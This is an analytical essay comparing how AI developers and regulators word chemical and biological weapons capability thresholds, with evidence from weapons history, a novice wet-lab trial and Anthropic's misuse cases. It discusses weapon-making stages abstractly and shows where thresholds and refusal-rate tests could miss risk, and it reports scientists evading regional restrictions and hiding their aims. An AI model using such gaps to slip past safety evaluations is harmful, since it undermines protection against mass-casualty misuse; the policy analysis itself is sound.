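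Anthropic's CB-2 describes a team that lacks a world-leading specialist and uses the model to fill the gap, whereas the condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a user who is already an expert and becomes more capable with the model's help. OpenAI defines "novice" in its High threshold but doesn't define "expert" in Critical. If someone who has just finished a PhD counts as an expert, the two thresholds cover much the same people. If only the leaders of a field count, a model could be good enough to replace one of them on Anthropic's team without giving those leaders any help that would count under OpenAI's condition.

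If a model could help a team design a weapon that no living specialist could design, even with years to try, it would clearly meet OpenAI's expert condition, provided the weapon were dangerous enough. It would fit CB-2's explanation less well, because the team could not have solved its problem by recruiting a specialist instead. Anthropic would almost certainly still treat the model as having crossed the threshold, but it would be relying on the threshold's purpose rather than its literal wording.

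OpenAI's automation condition, by contrast, covers "a regulated or novel biological threat", so the threat can be one that governments already know about and control. The condition doesn't mention experts or an amount of harm, and it doesn't cover chemical weapons. To meet it, a model must be able to finish the work "without human intervention". Such a model would be dangerous mainly because its users would need hardly any skill, which is also the concern behind the novice thresholds. The cost of the equipment might still keep the number of possible attackers small.

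Taken literally, "without human intervention" would exclude a model that did everything itself but needed a person to correct one fault. The same model might well reach High, as long as novices could make the correction. OpenAI does not specify how much human involvement would be too much, although a system that needs five minutes of someone's time is much closer to full automation than one that needs a trained assistant all day.

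CB-2 has no equivalent condition. If a model could make a known weapon with no human help, Anthropic would have to consider it under CB-1, as help to people with basic training. The model could therefore reach OpenAI's upper threshold but only Anthropic's lower one.

When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The same rule applies to cyberattacks. Constantin reported that when Astra neared that threshold in August 2026, OpenAI paused work on it and put its largest training run on hold. Three months later, OpenAI launched two GPT-6.2 models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), it rated them Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. A halt can therefore be temporary, and a Critical rating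 for biology would not necessarily prevent a model's release.

### Who covers state programmes now?

Google DeepMind's current framework has two chemical and biological levels, both about help to "low to medium resourced actors", and no separate level for state programmes. A team like the one in Anthropic's footnote, with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs, might count as medium resourced, but a large state programme presumably would not.

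Anthropic's upper threshold no longer names states, and OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't mention them. This may be sensible, because a wealthy state can probably hire leading specialists already, while a smaller group that could never recruit one has much more to gain from a model that replaces them. States that do gain from a model can still fall under the current wording if the weapon is novel and the other conditions are met.

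Suppose a state programme with its own experts uses a model to produce a known weapon in half the time. In March 2025, the model could have reached Anthropic's upper threshold, which gave "substantially accelerating existing processes" as an example. Today, CB-1 doesn't apply because the experts are too well trained, and CB-2 doesn't apply because the weapon isn't novel. The model is also below OpenAI's High threshold, which is about novices, and below Critical, because people are still doing the work and the threat isn't new. It could reach one of Google's levels only if the programme were small enough to count as medium resourced.

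A model this capable might also help novices, and would then reach the lower thresholds. But some help is useful only to people who already have trained staff and working facilities. Such help could make a state programme considerably more dangerous without reaching any current Anthropic or OpenAI threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

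## Where the wording puts production, scale-up and delivery

Of the nine companies whose capability thresholds METR quoted in December 2025, only Meta mentions scale-up by name. This is still true in the newer versions from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The other companies refer to making a weapon with broad verbs such as "create" and "develop", or leave the stages to unpublished material. Delivery appears more often, usually as "deploy", but OpenAI doesn't mention it in either of its thresholds.

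A text can name a stage, imply it with a broader verb, leave it to unpublished scenarios or test questions, or omit it. Amazon names production by writing "produce". The verb "create" implies production, because it must include making something, but it doesn't settle whether the model has to help make a large amount. The line between naming and implying is partly a matter of judgement. In the table below, "release", "deliver" and "dissemination" count as naming delivery, while "deploy" only implies it.

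The table also includes Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026, which shares its name with OpenAI's legal document. The wording for Amazon, xAI (the developer of the Grok models), Magic (which builds coding models) and G42 (a technology company in Abu Dhabi) is from METR's survey. The last two rows are legal definitions of risk, which developers must take into account when writing their own thresholds.

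| Text | Exact words | Production | Scale-up | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | "create/obtain and deploy" | Implied; named in the heading | Absent | Implied |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | "agent design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination" | Named only in the heading | Absent | Named |
| High (OpenAI) | "create" | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Critical (OpenAI) | "develop"; "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" | Implied | Absent | Absent |
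| Example for the top legal tier (OpenAI) | "full design-acquisition-production-deployment pipeline" | Named | Absent | Implied |
| CCL and TCL (Google) | "uplift in reference scenarios" | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Scenario for skilled groups (Meta) | "procure and scale up production" | Named | Named | Absent |
| General description (Microsoft) | "develop and deploy" | Implied | Absent | Implied |
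| Amazon | "reliably produce and deploy" | Named | Absent | Implied |
| xAI | "restricted queries" | Left to an internal test | Left to an internal test | Left to an internal test |
| Magic | "synthesize" | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| G42 | "developing a biological weapon" | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| EU Code of Practice | "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" | Implied | Absent | Named |
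| California's SB 53 | "creation or release" | Implied | Absent | Named |

### Create, obtain and deploy

The slash in CB-1's "create/obtain and deploy" makes production optional. A model could reach the threshold by helping people obtain and deploy a weapon, even if it couldn't help anyone make one. Anthropic seems to use "production" in the threshold's heading, "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", as a label for the whole danger, although the word suggests a narrower concern.

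The word "and" is more ambiguous. Most people would agree that you helped a friend cook and serve dinner even if you only helped with the cooking. On this looser reading, a model that helps a great deal with creating a weapon reaches CB-1 even if it doesn't help with deployment. On the stricter reading, it has to help with both.

Anthropic has used both "and" and "or" in this threshold. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum quoted the earlier version as help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. METR quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, also from May 2025, as "create/obtain and deploy". If Anthropic thought these meant the same thing, it probably intended the looser reading. But the current threshold uses only "and", and a tester who had never seen the older wording could reasonably choose the stricter reading.

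CB-1 doesn't mention quantity, but its condition about harm may imply it. The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the experts GAO consulted linked mass casualties to quantity as well as quality. One tester might therefore treat scale-up as part of creating such a weapon, while another might argue that the condition is about the weapon's potential and so count help with making any amount of it.

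### The list in CB-2

CB-2 has the most detailed list of stages of any developer's threshold and is the only one to mention formulation. To reach it, a model must let a team accomplish "end-to-end agent design and deployment", which Anthropic expands in brackets into design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination. Although the heading is "Novel chemical/biological weapons production", the list doesn't include production, scale-up or acquisition.

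There are at least two ways to read this omission. Production may be part of the end-to-end path even though it isn't listed, since "including" usually introduces examples and getting from design to deployment would normally involve production. On this reading, a model that fails at production is below CB-2. Alternatively, the list may cover only the work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. A model could then reach CB-2 without helping with production, as long as the team could manage it some other way. Anthropic doesn't explain which it means, and the first reading sets a much higher bar.

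The qualifier "as relevant" allows an evaluator to leave out a listed stage, which makes sense if that stage doesn't arise for a particular weapon. But Anthropic doesn't specify what the stage has to be relevant to. It could be the weapon, the team's existing skills, or the gap that a specialist would fill.

Suppose a model matches the specialists at everything on the list except dissemination. If the evaluator considers dissemination relevant, the model is below CB-2. If the evaluator decides that this team wouldn't need a specialist for it, the model may have reached the threshold. Evaluators can add stages to the list because of the word "including" and remove some because of "as relevant", so a finding about CB-2 is hard to interpret unless Anthropic also reports which stages it treated as relevant, and why.

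### OpenAI's single verb

The only word for a stage in OpenAI's High threshold is "create", which, read literally, does not cover delivery. The framework's introduction refers to "creating and using" biological or chemical weapons, so OpenAI distinguishes between the two, but the High threshold includes only the first. The Critical threshold's example of a dangerous "threat vector" is a biological agent, which suggests that a "threat" can exist before anyone has a way to deliver it.

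However, the harm OpenAI associates with High is terror "events", which require somebody to use the weapon. OpenAI is therefore worried about attacks but measures the ability to create what an attacker would use. Measuring creation would be sensible if it were the main obstacle to an attack, but OpenAI doesn't claim in the framework that it is. A model that helped novices only with delivery would be below High as worded, even if it made attacks considerably more likely.

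The automation condition in Critical requires a model to complete a "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle", so either kind of cycle is enough if the model finishes it. OpenAI's legal framework repeats this wording for its top risk tier and adds an example in which a model "autonomously executes" a pipeline from design through acquisition and production to deployment.

OpenAI's thresholds and tiers mention production by name only in the example, which covers more than the sentence it illustrates. A model that could complete a full synthesis cycle, but could neither acquire what it needed nor deploy the result, would match the sentence but not the example. Presumably the sentence takes priority, but an evaluator who designed a test around the example would flag a model later than the sentence requires.

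### Google's reference scenarios

Google describes its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category as the risk of models assisting in the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat. Because of the "and/or", help with any one of these falls within the category. Google uses the same phrase for cyberattacks, so it evidently didn't choose the individual words, such as "preparation", to stand for particular stages of making a weapon.

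The phrase describes the category and isn't part of either threshold. The CCL and the TCL both depend on the unpublished "reference scenarios". Google says it sets a CCL by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then working out the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need, so it must have decided which stages matter. But outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios cover scale-up and delivery thoroughly or stop well before them.

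Google's previous wording was a little more informative because it indicated what kind of work the threshold covered. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum quoted the threshold as significant help with "dual-use scientific protocols", meaning scientific procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. The new wording may cover more stages, but readers can't confirm that from the text.

Google could publish the names of the stages each scenario covers and still keep the details private. Anthropic's list for CB-2 does roughly this in a few words, without describing how to carry out any stage.

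### Scale-up in Meta's framework

Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and describes one or more "threat scenarios" that could lead to each. A model reaches Meta's High level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios. In one, a well-resourced group of highly skilled people can "procure and scale up production" of a high-impact biological or chemical agent.

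Meta names scale-up only for skilled groups. Its two scenarios for people with low or moderate skill involve succeeding at "complex chemical or biological workflows" and increasing the impact of attacks that would otherwise be small. Either could include scale-up, but Meta doesn't say whether it does. Meta withholds the full steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security.

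Meta's scale-up scenario does not mention delivery, while CB-2, Anthropic's upper threshold, lists dissemination but not scale-up. Both are about well-resourced teams, so a model that helped such a team only with scale-up could reach Meta's High level while staying below Anthropic's upper threshold.

It isn't clear how far Meta tests for scale-up. The scenario mentions scale-up, but the only ability Meta gives as an example is PhD-level knowledge of the relevant specialities. A model could have that knowledge and still be little help with scale-up, or could help in ways that a knowledge test would miss. Meta may well test for more, since the ability is only an example.

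Meta has also changed its scenarios for less skilled people. In the earlier version quoted by METR, these people acquired "scientific and operational capabilities", and a separate scenario covered small groups that could "consistently execute" complex laboratory procedures. The current version omits "operational" from the first scenario and replaces the second. The practical side of the work is therefore less visible in the scenarios about the people most likely to struggle with it.

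### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft's general description covers significant uplift to "an actor seeking to develop and deploy" a weapon. The "and" here joins the actor's aims, whereas the similar "and" in CB-1 joins the things the model helps with. Under Microsoft's wording, help with any part of the project could count, provided the actor intends to complete all of it.

The more detailed levels that METR quoted from Microsoft in December 2025 are less consistent. A model can reach High by giving an expert meaningful uplift in the ability to "develop and deliver" a novel threat. It can reach Critical by helping an expert "develop" a highly dangerous one, with no requirement for delivery. Microsoft may think that developing something so dangerous is alarming enough by itself, or the omission may be an accident of drafting.

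Amazon's threshold requires a model to enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. This is the most demanding threshold for people with little training because they must manage both stages reliably. The Frontier Model Forum treats words such as "reliable" as a check on whether help would work in the real world. But few people would call a model's help reliable if it gave each novice a 1 in 20 chance of success, even though that result would be frightening.

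xAI's threshold has no stage words because it is a different kind of threshold. The company accepts a system for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal set about biology and chemistry. This measures how often the system answers, which depends on its safeguards as well as its knowledge. A single rate can also hide an uneven result. If 4 of 100 restricted questions concerned scale-up, a system could answer all 4, refuse the other 96 and pass with a rate of 4%.

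### What the EU Code and SB 53 cover

The European Union's Code of Practice lists the most stages. As METR quotes it, the risk includes significantly lowering barriers, or significantly increasing potential impact, in the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials". Production isn't on the list, though it could fall under "development". The reference to impact might cover help with making larger amounts, since impact can depend on quantity, but the Code doesn't state this.

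California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon, if this could materially contribute to enough deaths, injuries or damage. The "or" means that expert-level help with release is sufficient without help with creation.

This leaves a gap between the legal definition and OpenAI's own tiers. OpenAI's legal framework uses the Code's six stage words almost unchanged in its general description of the risk, but its tier for help to novices uses only "create", as High does. A model that gave novices expert-level help only with release could pose a risk that SB 53 covers without fitting that tier's description. OpenAI makes its decisions holistically and might well act anyway, but the tier's wording wouldn't require it to.

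### One stage or the whole path?

These differences matter most when a model helps with some stages and not others. Significant help with any one of the listed stages meets a single-stage threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum's "obtain, produce, or deploy" is the clearest example. An end-to-end threshold requires help across the whole path. CB-2 uses the term "end-to-end", and Amazon's "produce and deploy" is close to an end-to-end threshold. OpenAI's "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" requires a complete cycle, but that cycle covers only making the threat.

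In a simplified model, an attack has four stages, A to D, and a group must succeed at all of them. If the chance of success at each stage doesn't depend on how the earlier stages went, the overall chance is *P* = *p*A × *p*B × *p*C × *p*D. With invented chances of 90% at A and B and 10% at C and D, *P* is 0.81%.

A model that makes stage A certain to succeed raises *P* to 0.9%, which is hardly any change, while one that makes stage C certain to succeed raises it to 8.1%, a tenfold increase. Help with a single stage can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of success at that stage without help. Help with an easy stage can therefore raise the overall chance by only a small factor, even if the model does very well when tested on that stage.

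A single-stage threshold, read literally, could cover both models, including the nearly harmless one. The model that makes an attack ten times as likely still wouldn't meet an end-to-end threshold, and neither would the other. An end-to-end threshold would trigger late because a group doesn't need one model to do everything. The group might already be good at the other stages, hire someone for them or use a second model.

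Much of what helps with one stage of making a weapon also helps students, doctors and drug companies, so if a threshold triggers early, safeguards that respond to all such help will block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic blocks less of this work by exempting some trusted users from its filters. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using its broad threshold primarily to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards. If crossing a threshold only leads to more testing, a false alarm does fairly little harm. If it means stopping development of the model, as at OpenAI's Critical threshold, there is a stronger case for requiring more than help with a single stage.

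The choice also affects how a developer can show that a model is below the threshold. For an end-to-end threshold, the developer only has to show that the model fails at one necessary stage, and can choose the stage where the model is weakest. For a single-stage threshold, the developer has to show that the model gives no significant help with any listed stage, which requires good tests for all of them. A developer with no test for delivery could still rule out an end-to-end threshold, but couldn't properly rule out one that includes "or deploy".

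Meta's approach falls between the two. Meta tries to simulate end-to-end paths to a catastrophic outcome, but a model reaches High if it would "substantially contribute" to one of them. The model that helped with C would probably count under this wording, and the one that helped with A would not. Google's "additional expected harm" could work similarly. This seems the best of the three approaches in principle, because it connects help with one stage to its effect on the whole. It also requires the most knowledge, since a developer has to estimate how hard each stage is without the model. Unless the developer publishes those estimates, outsiders can't check whether it treated the right stages as hard.

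### Chemical and biological weapons together

None of the nine companies has a separate threshold for chemical weapons, either in the wording that METR quoted or in the newer versions. Anthropic's CB-1 covers "chemical and/or biological weapons", so help with either kind is enough to meet it, and CB-2 applies one list of stages to both. OpenAI's High threshold covers "biological or chemical threats". Google, Microsoft and Amazon group the two with radiological and nuclear weapons, as do the EU Code and SB 53. Magic and G42 have thresholds for biological weapons but not for chemical weapons.

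Developers treat biological weapons separately in a few places, mostly at the upper levels. OpenAI's condition about full automation applies only to biological threats. Meta's outcome for weapons with novel capabilities also covers only biological weapons, while its other two outcomes cover both chemical and biological weapons. Meta's scale-up scenario was limited to biological agents in the earlier version, but now includes chemical agents too.

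Using the same wording for chemical and biological weapons is simpler and avoids arguments about borderline cases. But it assumes that the same terms for each stage suit both kinds of weapon, and none of the frameworks explains why they should. If a stage were a serious obstacle for one kind and a minor one for the other, a single threshold couldn't reflect the difference. The phrase "as relevant" gives Anthropic some room to adjust CB-2 for this, and Google may handle it in its unpublished scenarios.

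The assumption matters most for OpenAI, because it relies on biological tests for both chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons separately, and says "significant physical barriers" are part of the reason it is still developing threat models for them. It gives no similar account of the practical barriers to chemical and biological weapons, so readers can't tell whether it expects the two to be alike.

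## What public evidence says about the steps that hold people back

A capability threshold is a useful warning only if it concerns help with something that stops people. The public literature describes four broad kinds of obstacle: information, hands-on skill, organisation, and access to controlled materials. An AI model most obviously supplies information. Scholars disagree about whether it can also supply skill, and few people have studied whether it can make up for poor organisation. Most thresholds refer to help with making a weapon, without specifying which obstacle the help overcomes.

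The evidence comes from historical research on weapons programmes, experiments with volunteers and, since September 2026, a developer's account of real users. The recent experiments all concern biology, so they don't test the chemical part of most thresholds.

### Skill and organisation in past programmes

The best-known historical work is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. It compares the biological weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The publisher's summary describes developing such weapons as difficult, slow and expensive, "rarely achieving the expected results whatever the magnitude of investment".

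Her explanation is mostly about people. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, describes some of the causes as internal to a programme, such as how leaders divide up the work and whether they manage by trust or by fear, and others as external, such as money, political priority and foreign help. The two superpowers fell short of their aims despite having plenty of scientists and facilities, and the three smaller programmes never came close. Secrecy made things worse, because leaders who feared exposure chose staff for loyalty over competence and organised the work to avoid detection.

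Much of the argument depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down, such as a baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready. In a later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some of this knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. More of it lies in an organisation's habits, so even a brilliant person cannot have all of it.

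Patel (2013) reports that Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, argued in a talk on her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* that analysts who assess these threats concentrate on written knowledge and forget tacit knowledge. She said they also tend to leave out the social setting in which a group works. In one of her examples, an informant on Iraq gave a technical account that impressed technical analysts so much that they didn't seek confirmation, although their non-technical colleagues could have told them that he drove a taxi.

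This research casts some doubt on the assumption behind Anthropic's upper threshold that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons. Large state programmes employed many specialists and still struggled, perhaps because some of the knowledge they needed was held by teams as a whole rather than by individual specialists.

The historical record also has a serious weakness as evidence about thresholds. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who contributed to the roundtable, admires the book but objects that it never defines success. A programme can fail to produce a usable battlefield weapon and still be able to kill a great many people. Developers' thresholds are about mass harm of this kind. Hymans believes the book's own cases imply that such harm is easier to achieve than a battlefield weapon, so the "failure" of a state programme is poor evidence that mass harm was out of its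 reach.

Hymans also finds the explanation incomplete. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the Soviet programme was organised in almost the worst possible way yet achieved far more than the smaller ones. She attributes this to the country's long scientific tradition, but Hymans replies that she still has to explain how such a badly managed programme made use of that tradition. Organisation matters, but five cases can't show how bad it has to be before a programme fails.

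Philip Egert, another reviewer, thinks the framework suits states better than terrorist groups, which can weigh a difficult weapon against cheaper and quicker kinds of violence. If he is right, the public has been protected partly because few groups have seriously tried to make such weapons. More groups might try if many people came to believe that AI had made the work easy.

All five programmes also predate AI chatbots. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, wondered in 2016 whether the book's conclusions would hold for newer biological tools. The history is a good reason to doubt that information alone is enough, but it cannot show how much a patient, well-informed assistant would have helped.

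### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well. The developers' safety filters were switched off, so refusals by the filters can't explain the results.

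Participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. The researchers registered their main question in advance, which was how many people in each group would complete a core set of three tasks.

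Very few did, and the group with AI did no better.

| Share completing the core set | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasts in the middle row come from a companion survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. On average, respondents expected AI to more than double the success rate.

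The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% is one person and could easily be chance. But this doesn't show that the models had no effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an improvement on such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only 36% of the time. Even if the odds had tripled, it would have missed the effect about one time in four.

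The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives roughly an 86% chance that AI helps at all. The group with AI also tended to get further before failing, and its completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls this a positive trend, which seems fair.

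Modest gains at separate stages can multiply into a larger one. If three stages were independent and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the overall chance would be about 2.7 times as high. The trial gives no sign of this. For the whole core set, the same analysis estimates a gain of 1.3 times, though the range is again wide enough to include a gain of more than double.

It is unclear whether an effect of this size would reach a threshold for help to novices, because the frameworks don't provide a number and Hong and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how much novice uplift counts as meaningful. The comparison is still relevant, because the control group had the internet of 2025 with all known AI tools blocked, which is close to Google's baseline of a world without generative AI.

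### What the trial left out

The trial tests hands-on skill better than any other public study, but it largely doesn't test the other obstacles. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so they didn't have to obtain them. They attempted each task separately rather than as part of one project, and none of the tasks involved scale-up, formulation or delivery. Everyone worked alone, so the trial also can't show whether AI helps a group organise itself. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, organising a group is the most important obstacle.

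Some of these conditions made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, and others made it harder. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study the subject outside their sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined group could take longer. The low success rates therefore don't measure a real attempt's chance of success.

The models are also old. Most were already available in June 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and people may also have become better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and that warning applies even more now.

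The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the trial's two named funders and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The advance registration and blind judging also help protect against a biased result.

### Why computer tests gave a different picture

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), published in the same month, appears to contradict the trial. Novices worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the low end of the confidence interval was 2.63. Experts with only the internet had also been tested on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

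The two results are compatible, because a correct answer completes a computer test, but someone in a laboratory still has to carry out the work. The models may have removed much of the information obstacle but little of the skill obstacle. The studies used different tasks and participants, however, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 does not measure tacit knowledge.

Part of the gap may come from how novices use AI. Zhang found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

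The laboratory trial is consistent with this. Participants with AI and those without it both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. How much participants used the models didn't predict success on the one task with enough data to check.

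In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, which made the question seem urgent, one of the trial's authors recalls in a post published by METR (2026). The trial gives strong grounds, at least for the models of mid-2025, for rejecting the inference that a novice with o3 was as good as a virologist, though readers could reasonably have drawn it from o3's score.

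### Can a model pass on tacit knowledge?

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think that safety assessments have relied far too much on tacit knowledge. The published summary of their paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND released on December 31, 2025, warns that such assessments, together with inadequate benchmarks, may create "a false sense of security". They think a model can describe in words some of what makes this kind of technical work succeed. They conclude from past cases and their own conversations with three models from 2024 that models can already guide a motivated user.

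The Belfer Center at Harvard similarly regards lower barriers as the most immediate risk and writes that AI tools can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge" that people used to gain over decades.

In her article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this kind of argument in two ways. First, people who lack basic skill in a field can't judge whether a model's advice is right, and even perfect advice doesn't give them the skill to follow it. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to check it in the laboratory. Second, she objects to defining tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that no one has written down yet. Some of it can become explicit when scientists work side by side, but the rest stays with individuals, teams and organisations.

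The disagreement is partly about definitions. Suppose only experienced workers know a certain trick, and a model learns to explain it. The Belfer Center could say that the model has replaced tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could answer that the trick was never tacit in the deeper sense, since it could be put into words. Both would agree that the trick is now easier to learn, but they disagree about how much of the necessary skill can be explained this way.

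The laboratory trial gives each side some support. In Brent and McKelvey's favor, five people completed the core set with no teacher and no AI. The internet-only group also did far better than the researchers expected on one task they had thought would be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Hands-on skill is therefore a less dependable barrier than the strongest claims about tacit knowledge suggest.

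But the group with AI didn't pull clearly ahead, as it should have if the models had conveyed skill as well as they conveyed information. A model's answers also can't show what a reader would manage to do with them. Brent and McKelvey argue well against relying on tacit knowledge as a safeguard, but their case that models have already overcome it is weaker.

They propose better benchmarks, built around the elements of success they identify, but say broader measures may still be needed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather have researchers observe what scientists can and can't do with AI in their real work. The two proposals complement each other fairly well, because a benchmark can cover many models with little effort and observation can show whether its scores reflect what scientists can do with AI in practice.

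She also complains that most assessments examine only the first stage of development, the design of an agent, even though each later stage needs different skills. She wants analysts to ask which stage a technology affects and whether the effect extends to other stages. Both questions are hard to answer when a threshold doesn't name the stages it covers.

### Access to materials

Public evidence is thinnest on controlled materials. The laboratory trial provided the materials, and the computer study didn't need any. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley values export controls because they disrupt and delay covert programmes even when they don't stop them, but her evidence covers programmes that predate modern AI.

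According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI can assist with harmful work, but that its effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain given the practical barriers to producing chemical and biological weapons. Governments commissioned the report from a large group of experts.

This matters for any threshold that includes the word "obtain" or "acquisition". Anthropic's planning trials, for example, stopped at written plans. A developer that concludes a model is safe because of material controls is relying on an obstacle its own tests don't measure.

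### The scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases

Until September 2026, there was almost no public evidence about who was trying to use AI for worrying biological work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) then described five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

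All five cases centre on working scientists rather than novices or terrorists. Four had links to state funding or a state-associated laboratory, and in the other the researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Users got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned the accounts but withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them.

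Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a skilled person who wanted a weapon would have good reason to make the work look medical. The scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic says the Soviet programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

One case raised extra concern because the work was to take place at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz for the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company didn't know "if the research was meant to be weaponised".

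Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, told Volz that they were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His claim goes beyond what Anthropic established. The headlines of Volz's article and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* both emphasize weapons, although both articles later report the uncertainty about intent.

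Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. It thinks the cases show that state-linked researchers are doing work that could be misused and are making some effort to use American models for it. It doesn't take them as a sign that a biological threat aided by Claude is imminent.

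The cases can't show how common such users are compared with dangerous novices, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and doesn't report how many people with little training its filters turned away. Novices may be rare among worrying users, or they may be easier to catch. Anthropic says that people who state a harmful aim openly are often less sophisticated.

### Between the novice and the expert team

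In the last two of the five cases, Claude's biological filter let most of the work through. Anthropic explains that this was by design, because the filter is meant to keep novices from information about known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and these users were scientists studying novel compounds.

Neither of Anthropic's thresholds fits these scientists well. They are too well trained for the lower one, and the upper one requires Claude to replace a world-leading specialist. The help Anthropic describes ranged from organising documents to real research assistance. OpenAI's expert condition fits them better, but only if the work leads to a highly dangerous new threat.

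People in this middle group may gain a lot from information because they already have the other things a project needs. In an example with invented numbers, a group must overcome three independent obstacles: information, skill and organisation. Every group has a 30% chance of overcoming the information obstacle without AI and a 60% chance with it. Novices have a 10% chance of overcoming the skill obstacle and a 20% chance of overcoming the organisation obstacle, so AI raises their overall chance of success from 0.6% to 1.2%. Trained researchers have chances of 90% and 80% on those two obstacles, so AI raises their overall chance from about 22% to 43%.

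The help doubles both groups' chances of success, so the uplift is the same when measured as a ratio. But it adds 36 times as much to the trained team's chance as to the novices'. Trials that recruit only novices would miss this difference. The example doesn't show which group adds more expected harm, because there are many more novices than trained teams and most trained researchers have no wish to hurt anyone.

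At a workshop in January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) discussed a similar division between risk from "diffusion", as more people gain an ability, and "amplification", as people who already have it become more capable. Participants thought that facing both risks made it harder to govern them with a single approach. They also noted that tacit knowledge complicates testing and that evaluation already lags behind the models.

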